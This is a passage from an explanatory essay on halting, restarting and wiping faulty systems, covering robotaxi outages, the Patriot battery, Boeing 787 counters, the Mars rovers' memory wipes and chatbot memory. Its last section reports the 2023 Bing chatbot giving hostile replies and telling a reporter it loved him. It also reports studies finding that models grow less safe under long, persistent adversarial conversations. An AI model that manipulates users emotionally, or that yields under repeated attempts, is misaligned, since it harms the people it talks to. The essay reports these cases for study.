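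*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its route. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move another Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, once for 53 minutes, and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold.

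Because the hotline was overloaded, people who could see a blocked road had trouble getting an order through to the car. At 5:43 p.m. a dispatcher called about a Waymo that was keeping a fire engine from a burning building near Grant Avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about the same car, according to *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story published by Mass Transit. She later told him that by 7 p.m. her teams had cleared the locations he named.

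Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service prevents new trips, but it does not move cars already stuck at junctions.

### Wuhan and other stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions.

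The police reported only a system failure. The commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the programmed response of stopping on the spot. One passenger recalled that customer service also blamed a network fault, but no official finding confirms this. If this explanation is right, the stopping rule had a worse flaw than Waymo's. A single car that loses its connection can stop and wait for help, but when the whole network fails, every car stops at the same time and none can receive advice.

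Baidu's cars reappeared in some outer districts of Wuhan in August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had not published the cause of the fault or its corrections. Outsiders so far cannot tell whether Baidu fixed the fault before the restart.

In a smaller stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars after the fireworks. Some stood for so long that their batteries ran flat, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove them. A stopped car with its computers running can stay in a safe state only until its battery runs out.

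### Changes since, and the case for stopping

Waymo says it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a district as having a power cut, so that cars there cross junctions with fewer requests. In the example above, this would lengthen the driving time between requests, which is probably more effective than hiring a few more assistants. The change also removes some human checks in unusual conditions. Waymo does not estimate in its filing how many requests the change would have prevented on 20 December.

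The fleet is also growing. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts it at more than 4,000 cars and reports that San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

Waymo told the Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rule-making. The city disagreed and asked for compulsory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with public agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Reuters that companies should also have to keep back-up remote operations for a catastrophic failure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said after the power cut that it was drafting standards for remote drivers. In China, a draft compulsory standard completed in June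 2026 would require cars to use their own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

Under these proposals, a car would still usually respond to a fault by stopping where it is, and the evidence mostly supports that. Koopman called the San Francisco stoppage an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. The city's filing lists delays and diverted crews but no injuries caused by the stopped cars, although it does not include what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. In the Cruise crash, the car misdiagnosed what had happened and moved at little more than jogging speed, which made severe injuries worse. If a car's software can't identify what is wrong, it can't determine which movements are harmless, and stopping at least gives a person time to check.

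This evidence is indirect, because none of these investigations compared cars that stopped with cars that drove on after similar faults. It is also strongest for a single car on a slow street. On a ring road, where other vehicles approach at speed, a car with working sensors and steering would often do better to continue to the next exit. A company can limit how many of its cars stop together by, for example, sending them back to their depots at the first sign of a power cut. Waymo's cars encountered unlit traffic lights for almost six hours before the company suspended the service.

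## Restarting before the fault appears: the Patriot battery and the Boeing 787

Some software faults build up so steadily with running time that an operator can restart the system before they do any harm, whereas an emergency stop or a roadside halt comes after something has gone wrong. Engineers call this build-up *software aging*, although only the data in working memory degrade, not the program itself.

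The build-up can take several forms. A small rounding error in a clock grows with every hour the clock runs. A counter that keeps rising eventually passes the largest number it can hold. A program with a memory leak reserves memory for each task and doesn't release it afterwards, until none is left. A restart frees the memory and sets the clock or counter back to zero, but the fault in the program remains, as Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) point out in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, so the build-up begins again as soon as the system is running.

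### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a computer, a communications unit and eight launchers. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), states that the battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

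The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving on. In the Gulf War, the batteries stayed in place, and the Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer calculates where the missile should be next and processes only the signals from that area, called the *range gate*. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. The calculation requires the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer had room for 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made each count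 too short by about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds, as *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto web page, explains. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was:

9.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
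| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The errors and distances come from the GAO report. Israeli forces recorded a 20 per cent shift on their own Patriots after 8 hours, and the last column scales that figure in proportion to running time. Once the shift reaches 50 per cent, the target is outside the gate and the system can't track it. The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, more than the 3,750 mph (1,676 metres per second) given in the body of the report. At the lower speed the gate would have shifted about 575 metres after 100 hours, still much too far for the system to track the target.

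Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, noticed that a slightly slow clock does not by itself explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same clock, nearly all of the error disappears in the subtraction. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, learned that programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to help with fast missiles, but had missed some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full clock error, which grew the longer the system ran and had reached 0.34 seconds, went into the result. Skeel does not name his sources,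 but his account explains how a clock error of one part in a million could matter.

### A warning without a number

The Army had two weeks' notice. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February and released a corrected version on the 16th. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how long a run was too long.

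The Project Office could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the data it had. If the gate shifts by 20 per cent in 8 hours, it reaches 50 per cent, the point at which the system loses its target, after 20 hours. But officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they assumed no other users ran their batteries for 8 hours or more at a time. US commanders had little evidence of their own to correct that assumption, because they had decided against using their portable data recorders for fear that a recorder might shut a battery down unexpectedly.

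The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. By the time of the attack, the battery had been running for at least 100 hours, so the crew had last started it around 21 February, the day of the warning, or earlier.

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every 8 hours would have kept the shift to 20 per cent and put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day, or 0.3 per cent of the time. A battery that had run for more than 20 hours without a restart could not track a Scud at all. Installing new software required a shutdown of at least one to two hours, in addition to the wait for delivery.

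Somebody had noticed the fault in time, and a restart would have cleared the accumulated error. Of the six conditions for a reset that removes the danger, only the second failed, because nobody ordered the restart. A restart would have let the battery track the missile and fire at it, but it might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

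### Four generators with the same counter

In 2015 engineers found a fault of this kind in the Boeing 787 airliner during laboratory testing. The aircraft has six generator control units, four of which belong to the main generators on the engines. Each unit contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a fail-safe mode. If the four main units were switched on at the same time, they all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft loses all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. In an order published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that the crew could lose control of the aircraft.

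The order gives neither the size of the counter nor the unit in which it counts. Haworth (2015), in *Stupid Software Errors*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 248 days is almost exactly the range of a 32-bit signed integer that goes up every hundredth of a second. Such a number can take 2³¹ steps from zero before it overflows, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

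The next step changes the number from its largest positive value to its largest negative one. The match is so close that it is probably not a coincidence.

This is a clear example of a common-cause failure. Four units that broke down independently would almost never do so in the same hour, but four units with the same counter, started at the same moment, are certain to fail together after 248 days. The fail-safe design of each unit does not help. Taking one faulty generator off the network is sensible when the other three can carry the load, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state with all four disconnected.

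The shared software would have done less harm if the units had started at different times. A unit restarted a week after the others would have failed a week after them. The FAA chose a simpler remedy and ordered airlines to switch off all power on the aircraft at least every 120 days. This takes an hour of work, which the FAA priced at $85. An airline that missed one restart but made the next on day 240 would still have been about eight days ahead of the failure. But switching off all the power resets every counter at the same time, so safety still depends on somebody keeping to the schedule.

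The FAA called the order an interim action because Boeing was still working on new software. In 2018 the FAA replaced it with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), which gave airlines until November 2019 to install that software in all six units. The compulsory restarts ended for each aircraft once the software was installed. Boeing had issued its first installation instructions in December 2015. An aircraft whose owner waited for the deadline could have depended on restarts for four and a half years.

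Owners had little financial reason to hurry. Installing the repair took five hours and cost $425 in labour, as much as five restarts, or about 20 months of them. Some aircraft needed other software updates at the same time, which could raise the cost to $1,785, or nearly seven years of restarts. The better argument for the repair is that it works even if a mechanic forgets a restart date. This is the reason for the sixth condition, that a system restarts only once someone has dealt with the cause. A scheduled restart does not meet that condition, but it is defensible as long as the deadline is known and the repair is on its way.

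The FAA (2016) ordered further restarts of the 787 after a report that all three flight control modules might reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. The FAA (2020) issued another order after a report that the aircraft might lose the function that detects out-of-date data on its internal network after 51 days, possibly without any warning to the crew. An airline that restarted its aircraft every 120 days, as the 2015 order required, could have run into either fault. A restart schedule protects only against known faults, and the interval must be shorter than the time the earliest of them takes to appear.

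### How often to restart

A planned restart makes the system unavailable for a while, but an unplanned failure usually does so for longer and at a worse time. Huang, Kintala and colleagues modeled this trade-off in *Software rejuvenation* (1995). They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a program that collected telephone billing data had to run continuously. They define *rejuvenation* as shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state, preferably when it is least busy. A long calculation can resume from its last saved state instead of starting over.

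In the model the program is healthy at first and later enters a degraded state, in which it still runs but may fail. From there it either fails and needs a repair, or the operator restarts it first. Dohi and colleagues give the average cost per hour of the two extreme policies, which in words are:

Restart at the first sign of degradation: cost of a restart ÷ (healthy time + restart time)

Never restart before a failure: cost of a failure ÷ (healthy time + degraded time + repair time)

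A hypothetical program runs well for 10 days and then begins to leak memory. It never fails in the first 10 days of leaking, and it is equally likely to fail at any time in the 20 days after that. A planned restart takes half an hour and costs $500, while a failure takes two hours to repair and costs $10,000.

| When the operator restarts the program | Average cost per hour | Share of time out of service |
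|---|---|---|
| Every day, healthy or not | $20.41 | 2.04% |
| At the first sign of leaking | $2.08 | 0.21% |
| After 9 days of leaking | $1.10 | 0.11% |
| After 10 days of leaking | $1.04 | 0.10% |
| After 11 days of leaking | $1.93 | 0.11% |
| Only after a failure | $13.85 | 0.28% |

Daily restarts are the most expensive choice in the table, costing even more than waiting for the program to fail. The cheapest time to restart is just before failures become possible. Restarting a day too early adds about 5 cents an hour, while restarting a day too late adds 89 cents, so an operator unsure of the date should choose the earlier one. The FAA's 120-day interval also errs on the early side, at less than half the 248 days before the fault appears.

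The table has a best restart date only because the risk of failure rises with time. Dohi and colleagues prove that if a degraded program is no more likely to fail on its tenth day than on its first, the operator gains nothing by waiting and should restart it either at once or not at all. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* uses a mathematical model to show that memory leaks make the risk rise. Without leaks, the failure rate in that model levels off.

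The operator also has to know that the degradation has begun, which the cost model assumes. A fixed schedule is enough for the 787 because its counter runs at a constant speed. A leak grows faster on busy days, so scheduled restarts will come too early in some weeks and too late in others. Castelli and colleagues (2001), at IBM, found that server clusters did better when restarts were triggered by a prediction of failure than when they happened at fixed intervals.

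Regular restarts can also reveal broken hardware, a benefit that these cost models leave out. Haworth notes that many control systems have a maximum running time because they test their hardware when they start up or shut down. A broken part that the system seldom uses can go unnoticed until the next test.

Preventive restarts work only if the build-up is in working memory. A chatbot's context window is a kind of working memory, and some operators have limited the length of conversations for a similar reason. If the data that cause a crash are in permanent storage, the system may keep restarting, as the Mars rover Spirit did in 2004.

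## Erasing the memory of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity

NASA landed two identical rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operated both by radio. They could not physically reach the rovers, so any means of stopping, restarting or erasing them had to be installed before launch or sent as a radio command.

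Each rover had 128 megabytes of random-access memory (RAM), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*. This working memory emptied every night when the rover switched off to save its batteries. Another 256 megabytes of flash memory, the kind used in digital cameras, kept pictures and measurements until the rover could send them to Earth. Both rovers developed faults connected with their flash memory, and engineers erased it. The wipe restored Spirit to normal operation, but Opportunity's faults came back within days.

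### Spirit's restart loop

On 21 January 2004, Spirit's eighteenth Martian day, or *sol*, its radio signal stopped 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the receiving station in Australia. Over the next two days, the rover responded to some commands with only a radio tone and to others not at all. One transmission was two minutes and 20 seconds of filler code. On sol 20, readable data arrived and showed that the computer had been restarting repeatedly. In Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004), the mission manager, Jennifer Trosper, put the number at 77 resets over two nights.

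Reeves and Neilson (2005), in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, reconstructed what had happened. Both worked on the rovers at JPL, Reeves as the architect of the flight software. A monitoring routine, similar in purpose to a watchdog timer, checked for tasks that had stopped running and forced a hard reset if it found one. According to Rayl (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, Reeves explained at the time that a reset often clears up such a problem completely. But on Spirit, the same error recurred after every start.

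The designers had prepared for an error that recurs at start-up. The software delayed the next reset by 15 minutes the first two times and an hour the third time, and then repeated the pattern. During each delay the rover could receive commands and use its radio, so people on Earth had a chance to intervene. At three resets every 90 minutes, Trosper's 77 resets would have taken about 38 hours.

A transmission got through only if it fell within one of these delays. Early on sol 19, a reset switched the radio off before it received any data, which explains the filler code. On sol 20, one radio session ran its full length because it fell within the one-hour delay, but some commands sent later that day arrived incomplete because a reset interrupted them. Longer delays would have made contact easier but slowed recovery from faults that a second or third restart can fix.

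The rover also carried more than one copy of its flight software and loaded a different copy at each reset. This protects against damage to one copy but not against a common-cause failure. On Spirit, every copy had the same flaw and opened the same files. Switching copies still helped engineers diagnose the problem, because damage to one copy could not explain an error that occurred with all of them. They focused on the flash memory, especially because no stored data had reached Earth since the trouble began.

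### Why the shutdown command failed

Spirit ran on solar panels and batteries, and its computer was supposed to switch off at about 15:30 each afternoon. On sols 19 and 20, the computer stayed on and drained the batteries. Engineers sent a shutdown command on sol 20 and, 50 minutes later, a command to transmit a tone. The tone arrived, which meant the rover had not shut down. Trosper said the team tried this three times with the same result.

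The shutdown command failed because of a software lock, which a task must hold while it changes the file system so that no other task can interfere. On Spirit, the failing task stopped while it held the lock and never released it. The shutdown routine needed the same lock to stop activity in the flash memory before it cut the power, and its programmers had set no limit on how long it would wait. The command therefore reached the rover, but the routine kept waiting for the failed task and did not shut the rover down. Candea and Fox's crash-only design avoids this weakness by keeping the off switch outside the component it stops.

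To save power, the team asked the operators of two Mars orbiters to turn off the beacons that prompted Spirit to transmit. Early on sol 21, the rover's software detected that the batteries were low and began its own shutdown, which failed for the same reason. Sometime between 4:28 and 6:15 a.m., the battery charger board disconnected the batteries, which finally turned the computer off. The board is a separate circuit that prevents the batteries from draining completely, and it didn't need the lock. At 8:57 a.m., sunlight on the solar panels started the computer again, with the contents of the flash memory unchanged.

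### Starting without the flash memory

That morning, engineers repeatedly sent a command for what they called *crippled mode*, one of the few commands that the rover's hardware could process without the software. The hardware set some bits in a register, a tiny piece of memory that the software reads as it starts up. If the bits were set, the software created an empty file system in RAM instead of using the one in flash, and gave it the same name. All other programs found their storage by that name, so they worked as usual, but with only about a tenth of the normal space.

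The team didn't yet know what was wrong. Trosper said they chose the command on a hunch from the lead software architect, who suspected the problem arose when the software opened the flash file system. The software started normally in crippled mode. Engineers then ordered a 24-hour shutdown and twice asked the rover for a tone, and this time it sent none. Opportunity was due to land within 12 hours.

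The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so Spirit started each morning in the faulty state again, and engineers had to resend the command before they could do any work. A temporary setting is a sensible default for a command that disables most of the storage, since a mistaken command does no lasting harm. But it made Spirit depend on daily contact with Earth.

Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode. They trace the idea for this mode to an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder. Engineers needed to know only roughly where the fault was to use it. The command would have worked against many other faults in the flash file system, including ones nobody had thought of.

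### Deleted files that still used memory

Spirit's problem came partly from having too many files, which was the first public explanation, and partly from files that engineers had already deleted.

The file system was a commercial product that came with the rover's operating system. At each startup it read every folder in the flash memory and built an index of them in RAM. Deleting a file freed its space in flash, but its entry stayed in the folder, with a mark replacing the first letter of its name. That entry still took up room in the index, so the size of the index depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held.

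Two wrong settings made this waste dangerous. The first let the index, which began with 256 kilobytes of RAM, take more in 256-kilobyte steps without limit. The rover normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, enough for about 16 steps. When the free memory ran out, the attempt to write a file should have failed so that the rest of the software could carry on. Because of the second setting, the operating system instead suspended the task that had asked for memory, without reporting an error, and the monitoring routine responded with a reset.

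On sol 18, a test of a mirror in one of the science instruments created many files recording the mirror's movements, and the memory ran out. The reset emptied the RAM, but the software then rebuilt the same oversized index from the same folders, and the next attempt to create a file failed again.

A restart could clear the Patriot battery's clock error but not this build-up, because the flash memory held a complete record of the build-up and every restart reproduced it.

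### Saving the evidence before the wipe

Engineers spent the next 11 sols on diagnosis and repair. They could send commands only between about 9:00, when sunlight powered up the rover, and 15:30, when the Earth set. The evidence they needed was in the flash memory, which the software could not open in crippled mode, so they had to find other ways to read it. They recovered the recordings from sol 18 and a history of the unused memory. According to Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004), a scan of the flash memory confirmed that opening the file system took more RAM than the rover had.

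On sol 27, the team deleted many obsolete files, most of them left over from the flight to Mars, and the folders that held them. The team had to delete the folders too because a deleted file's entry disappears only when its folder is removed. The rover then started in its normal mode and no longer reset itself.

The team still chose to erase everything. The resets and failed attempts to write files had damaged some of the stored data, so the recovery mechanism had caused a second fault. Before the wipe, Spirit sent its most important remaining data to Earth, including observations of the atmosphere made while the European orbiter Mars Express flew overhead.

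Early on sol 32, engineers started the rover in crippled mode and copied the flight software into RAM as a backup. A sequence of commands then erased the flash memory one small piece at a time. After each piece, the sequence checked that both stored copies of the flight software were intact, and it would have stopped at the first failed command or damaged copy. The team took these precautions partly because it could not yet rule out a fault in the flash chips. Afterwards the rover created a new file system and started normally. Scientific work resumed on sol 33.

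Wiping the memory earlier might have got the rover working sooner, but it would have destroyed the record of what had gone wrong. Without that record, the team could easily have assumed that the successful restart meant the problem was fixed. The wipe removed the accumulated entries but left the design flaw and both wrong settings in the software, so the index would have started to grow again with the first new files. In early February, engineers expected to repeat the wipe every one or two weeks.

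### Changes to both rovers

Better software made such frequent wipes unnecessary. A version the team installed in April 2004 removed the entries of deleted files at each start, before it opened the file system. The shutdown routine waited only a limited time for the flash memory, and if the routine failed to finish, a hardware alarm clock cut the power. After several resets in a row, the rover would enter crippled mode automatically. Engineers could make that mode permanent by setting a bit that survived a loss of power.

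The operators also began monitoring the free memory on both rovers, with orders to stop all science and engineering work if it fell to 800 kilobytes. They started deleting files within 24 hours of receiving them, instead of 48.

The team did not set a fixed limit on the size of the index, an obvious correction that Reeves and Neilson call the right solution in hindsight. Nobody knew how the commercial software would behave when it reached the limit, and finding out would have required long tests when the rovers, built for three months of work, were already a month or more into it. The team's decision was reasonable, because the new software prevented the build-up and the operators would have advance warning if it happened anyway.

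The team could have foreseen the first failure. Some of the programmers knew before launch that the index could grow, and planned to choose the final settings after tests had shown how much memory it needed. They never finished that investigation, because the project had only three years from concept to launch and other work seemed more urgent. Data from one rehearsal on Earth showed the free memory shrinking, but nobody looked at them until after the failure. Spirit had also been transmitting figures on its free memory since launch, but the usual analysis tools could not read the format, and only a few members of the software team knew the figures existed.

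Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything but a rehearsal longer than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and the schedule left no time for one. That seems too generous, given that the downward trend was visible in a rehearsal the team did run. A graph of free memory would have taken much less time than a longer test. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004), the agency's official summary, makes seven recommendations, including data on system resources, automated analysis of test results and avoiding that type of file system.

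### Opportunity's failing memory

Opportunity ran for years without serious trouble of this kind. *Getting back on the road* (Sosland, Seibert and colleagues, 2015) reports that in early 2011 the rover began to have occasional errors when it wrote to its flash memory. From 2013, many of the errors came with unexpected resets. *Memory Reformat Planned for Opportunity Mars Rover* (JPL, 2014) reports a dozen resets in August 2014, each of which took a day or two to recover from. The rover also had what engineers called "amnesia" events, in which it failed to save data to flash before its nightly shutdown and lost the data when it powered down.

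JPL thought worn-out memory cells were the most likely cause of the problem. A flash cell wears out after a limited number of writes, and this memory had been in use for more than ten years. Reformatting erases the memory, tests the cells and marks the bad ones so that the software avoids them. A wipe can therefore work around a hardware fault if there are only a few bad cells and the test detects them.

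The preparations followed the lessons from Spirit. Engineers ran Opportunity in crippled mode for two sols to confirm that it could work without flash (Rayl, 2014, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*). They had it transmit its stored data to Earth and copied the files it would need afterwards to a different kind of permanent memory. The wipe went smoothly but left 0.758 per cent less storage space than before. Rayl notes that exactly the same amount had remained on Spirit after a reformatting. Two memories are unlikely to wear out by the same number of bytes, so the missing space probably has another explanation and is weak evidence that the test found worn cells.

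The faults soon returned, and engineers tried one remedy after another.

| Date | What engineers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2014 | Erased and reformatted the flash memory | An error from one section, Bank 7, after a week, then three amnesia events by 20 September |
| 4 December 2014 | Reformatted it again | Resets on 6 and 7 December |
| 8 December 2014 | Started the rover without flash | Three months of work with data held only in RAM |
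| March 2015 | Installed software that avoids Bank 7 and reformatted a third time | An amnesia event after five days, but no resets in the first week |
| 23 May 2015 | Returned to RAM after unexplained resets | Nearly four months of work without flash |
| September 2015 | Tried the flash memory again, twice | A handful of amnesia events and one reset |

*Opportunity In No-Flash Mode* (Mars Daily, 2014) gives the December dates, and *Mars Rover Opportunity Update* (Baalke, 2015) reports the decision in May.

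Avoiding Bank 7 was the most promising of these steps, because engineers had traced some of the earlier errors to it. The rover lost 32 megabytes of storage and kept 192, more than it had needed on all but a few days of the mission, according to JPL's *NASA Reformats Memory of Longest-Running Mars Rover* (2015). But many of the errors had never been traced to a particular bank. After the amnesia event five days later, the project manager, John Callas, said in JPL's *Rover Amnesia Event Follows Latest Memory Reformatting* (2015) that the cause was still unclear.

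Engineers then read out Bank 7 address by address to look for errors. *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (Rayl, 2015) reported that, halfway through, they had found it perfectly erased. They began to consider a cause that could affect all the banks, such as the power supply. That would have been more worrying, because another bank of the same flash memory held most of the flight software. The team looked into storing a spare copy of the software in the other kind of permanent memory.

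JPL had not established a cause, so the diagnosis of a hardware fault is an inference. Three wipes had removed any bad data in the memory, but the errors returned each time and became more frequent as the rover aged. A programming error could also survive a wipe, as Spirit's did, but the software had run for about seven years before the first of these write errors, so failing hardware is the more likely explanation.

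A memory wipe can clear faults in stored data but not in the hardware that stores it. Erasing Spirit's stored folders ended its repeated restarts because the fault was in those folders. Opportunity's fault was probably in the storage circuits, so its errors continued after the wipe. The two cases had looked alike from Earth, since both rovers had repeated resets and trouble with stored data. A wipe can therefore serve as a test. If the same errors return within days, the old data did not cause them, and another wipe is unlikely to help.

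### Working without the faulty part

Crippled mode began as an emergency measure but became Opportunity's normal way of working. Because RAM emptied every night, the rover had to send each day's data before it shut down, so it could collect only as much as it could send in one day. With flash, it had been able to take a large panorama and drive on while it transmitted the pictures over several days. At first, engineers also had to send live commands on the first sol of each plan, according to Mars Daily's *Team Working on Strategy to Fix Flash Memory Issue* (2015).

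A missed transmission could now mean lost data. In February 2016, a problem at a receiving station on Earth blocked a day's results, and staff came in over a holiday weekend to have the orbiter resend them before new data overwrote them (Rayl, 2016). Even so, Bill Nelson, the chief of engineering, said in Rayl's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* of January 2016 that working this way had "little impact" on the mission. The rover drove, took photographs and analysed rocks throughout the winter.

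Curiosity, a later rover, had two computers, which gave engineers another option. Six months after it landed, flash memory errors prevented the main computer from switching off to recharge, much as a software lock had done on Spirit. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a repost of a NASA lesson, controllers switched to the backup computer. Curiosity could work again, but for a time it had no dependable spare computer.

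## Clearing the memory of chatbots and AI agents

Like the Mars rovers, a chatbot has a working memory that empties often and storage that lasts. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so the information it has about a user comes from text that the surrounding software sends with each request. The software collects this text from several places, and each of the usual ways of clearing a chatbot's memory clears only some of them.

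### What a chatbot stores and what clears it

The context window holds the current conversation, and its size is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). It also has to hold every web page, email or program output that an agent reads, so it can fill quickly. When it is nearly full, the software usually carries out *compaction*: it asks a model to summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents typically do this when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full.

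Other text outlasts the conversation. *Saved memories* are notes about the user or about earlier work, which the software looks up and inserts into later conversations. Agents also create and edit files. Finally, whoever operates the system writes standing instructions, often in a *system message* that the software sends with every conversation. Products differ in the details, but the usual arrangement is this:

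| Stored text | New conversation | "Delete memory" button | Reinstallation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Starts empty | Leaves it | Ends it, though a saved transcript may remain |
| Compaction summary | Starts without it | Usually leaves it | Ends it, unless the session files remain |
| Saved memories | Leaves them | Removes the visible entry | Leaves them if they are on a company's servers or in a folder the installer keeps |
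| Files | Leaves them | Leaves them | Usually leaves them |
| Operator's instructions | Sends them again | Leaves them | Brings back the default ones; custom ones may be lost |

Deleting a memory entry often leaves some of its content behind. Besides the summaries written from the entry, copies can remain in logs and search indexes, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). If the agent has already read the entry in the current conversation, the text also stays in the context window, but the user can avoid this by starting a new conversation after deleting the entry. Some products make deletion itself difficult. Munirathinam (2026) notes in *memorywire* that the memory system Cognee doesn't reveal its internal record numbers when a program adds an entry, so an outside program can't delete a single record.

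### Bing's limit of five turns

Microsoft used new conversations as a safeguard in February 2023, soon after it released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In some long conversations, the chatbot gave erratic and hostile replies. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such episodes, recounts that the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other.

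Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context, so earlier messages could no longer affect the replies. Microsoft expected this to inconvenience few people, since most found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

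Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing chats was a preventive restart, like the regular power-off of the Boeing 787. Microsoft said replies might become inconsistent from about 15 turns, according to *Microsoft's Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*, so the limit left a wide margin. But the number of turns is only a rough measure of a conversation's length, because one user may type a short question while another pastes in a whole report.

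Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 chats a day, and expected to relax them further, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. The cap had given Microsoft time but had not changed the model, so a longer conversation could still go wrong in the same way.

### How behaviour changes over a long conversation

Newer research gives some support to Microsoft's explanation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with repeated attempts to reach one harmful goal over many turns, and scored the replies throughout. Models from several companies became less safe as the conversation went on, even when they had handled the first turn well. The experiment did not isolate the cause, which might be the length of the conversation, the persistence of the attempts or something else.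 A new conversation would probably restore the safer first-turn behaviour, but the same person could start the attempt again.

Behaviour need not get steadily worse, however. *Drift No More?* (2025) measures how far a model has drifted from its original task by comparing it with a reference model that keeps to the goal. The measure is the *KL divergence*, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

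D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

summed over every possible output x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The paper argues that under mild assumptions this number settles at a stable level.

A made-up rule shows how that could happen. Suppose each turn adds one unit of drift and corrects a fifth of what has already built up:

drift after the next turn = 0.8 × drift now + 1

The drift rises towards 5 units, where the correction cancels the addition. It is 3.4 units after five turns and 4.8 after fifteen. Capping such a conversation at five turns would reduce the drift somewhat, but capping it at fifteen would barely reduce it.

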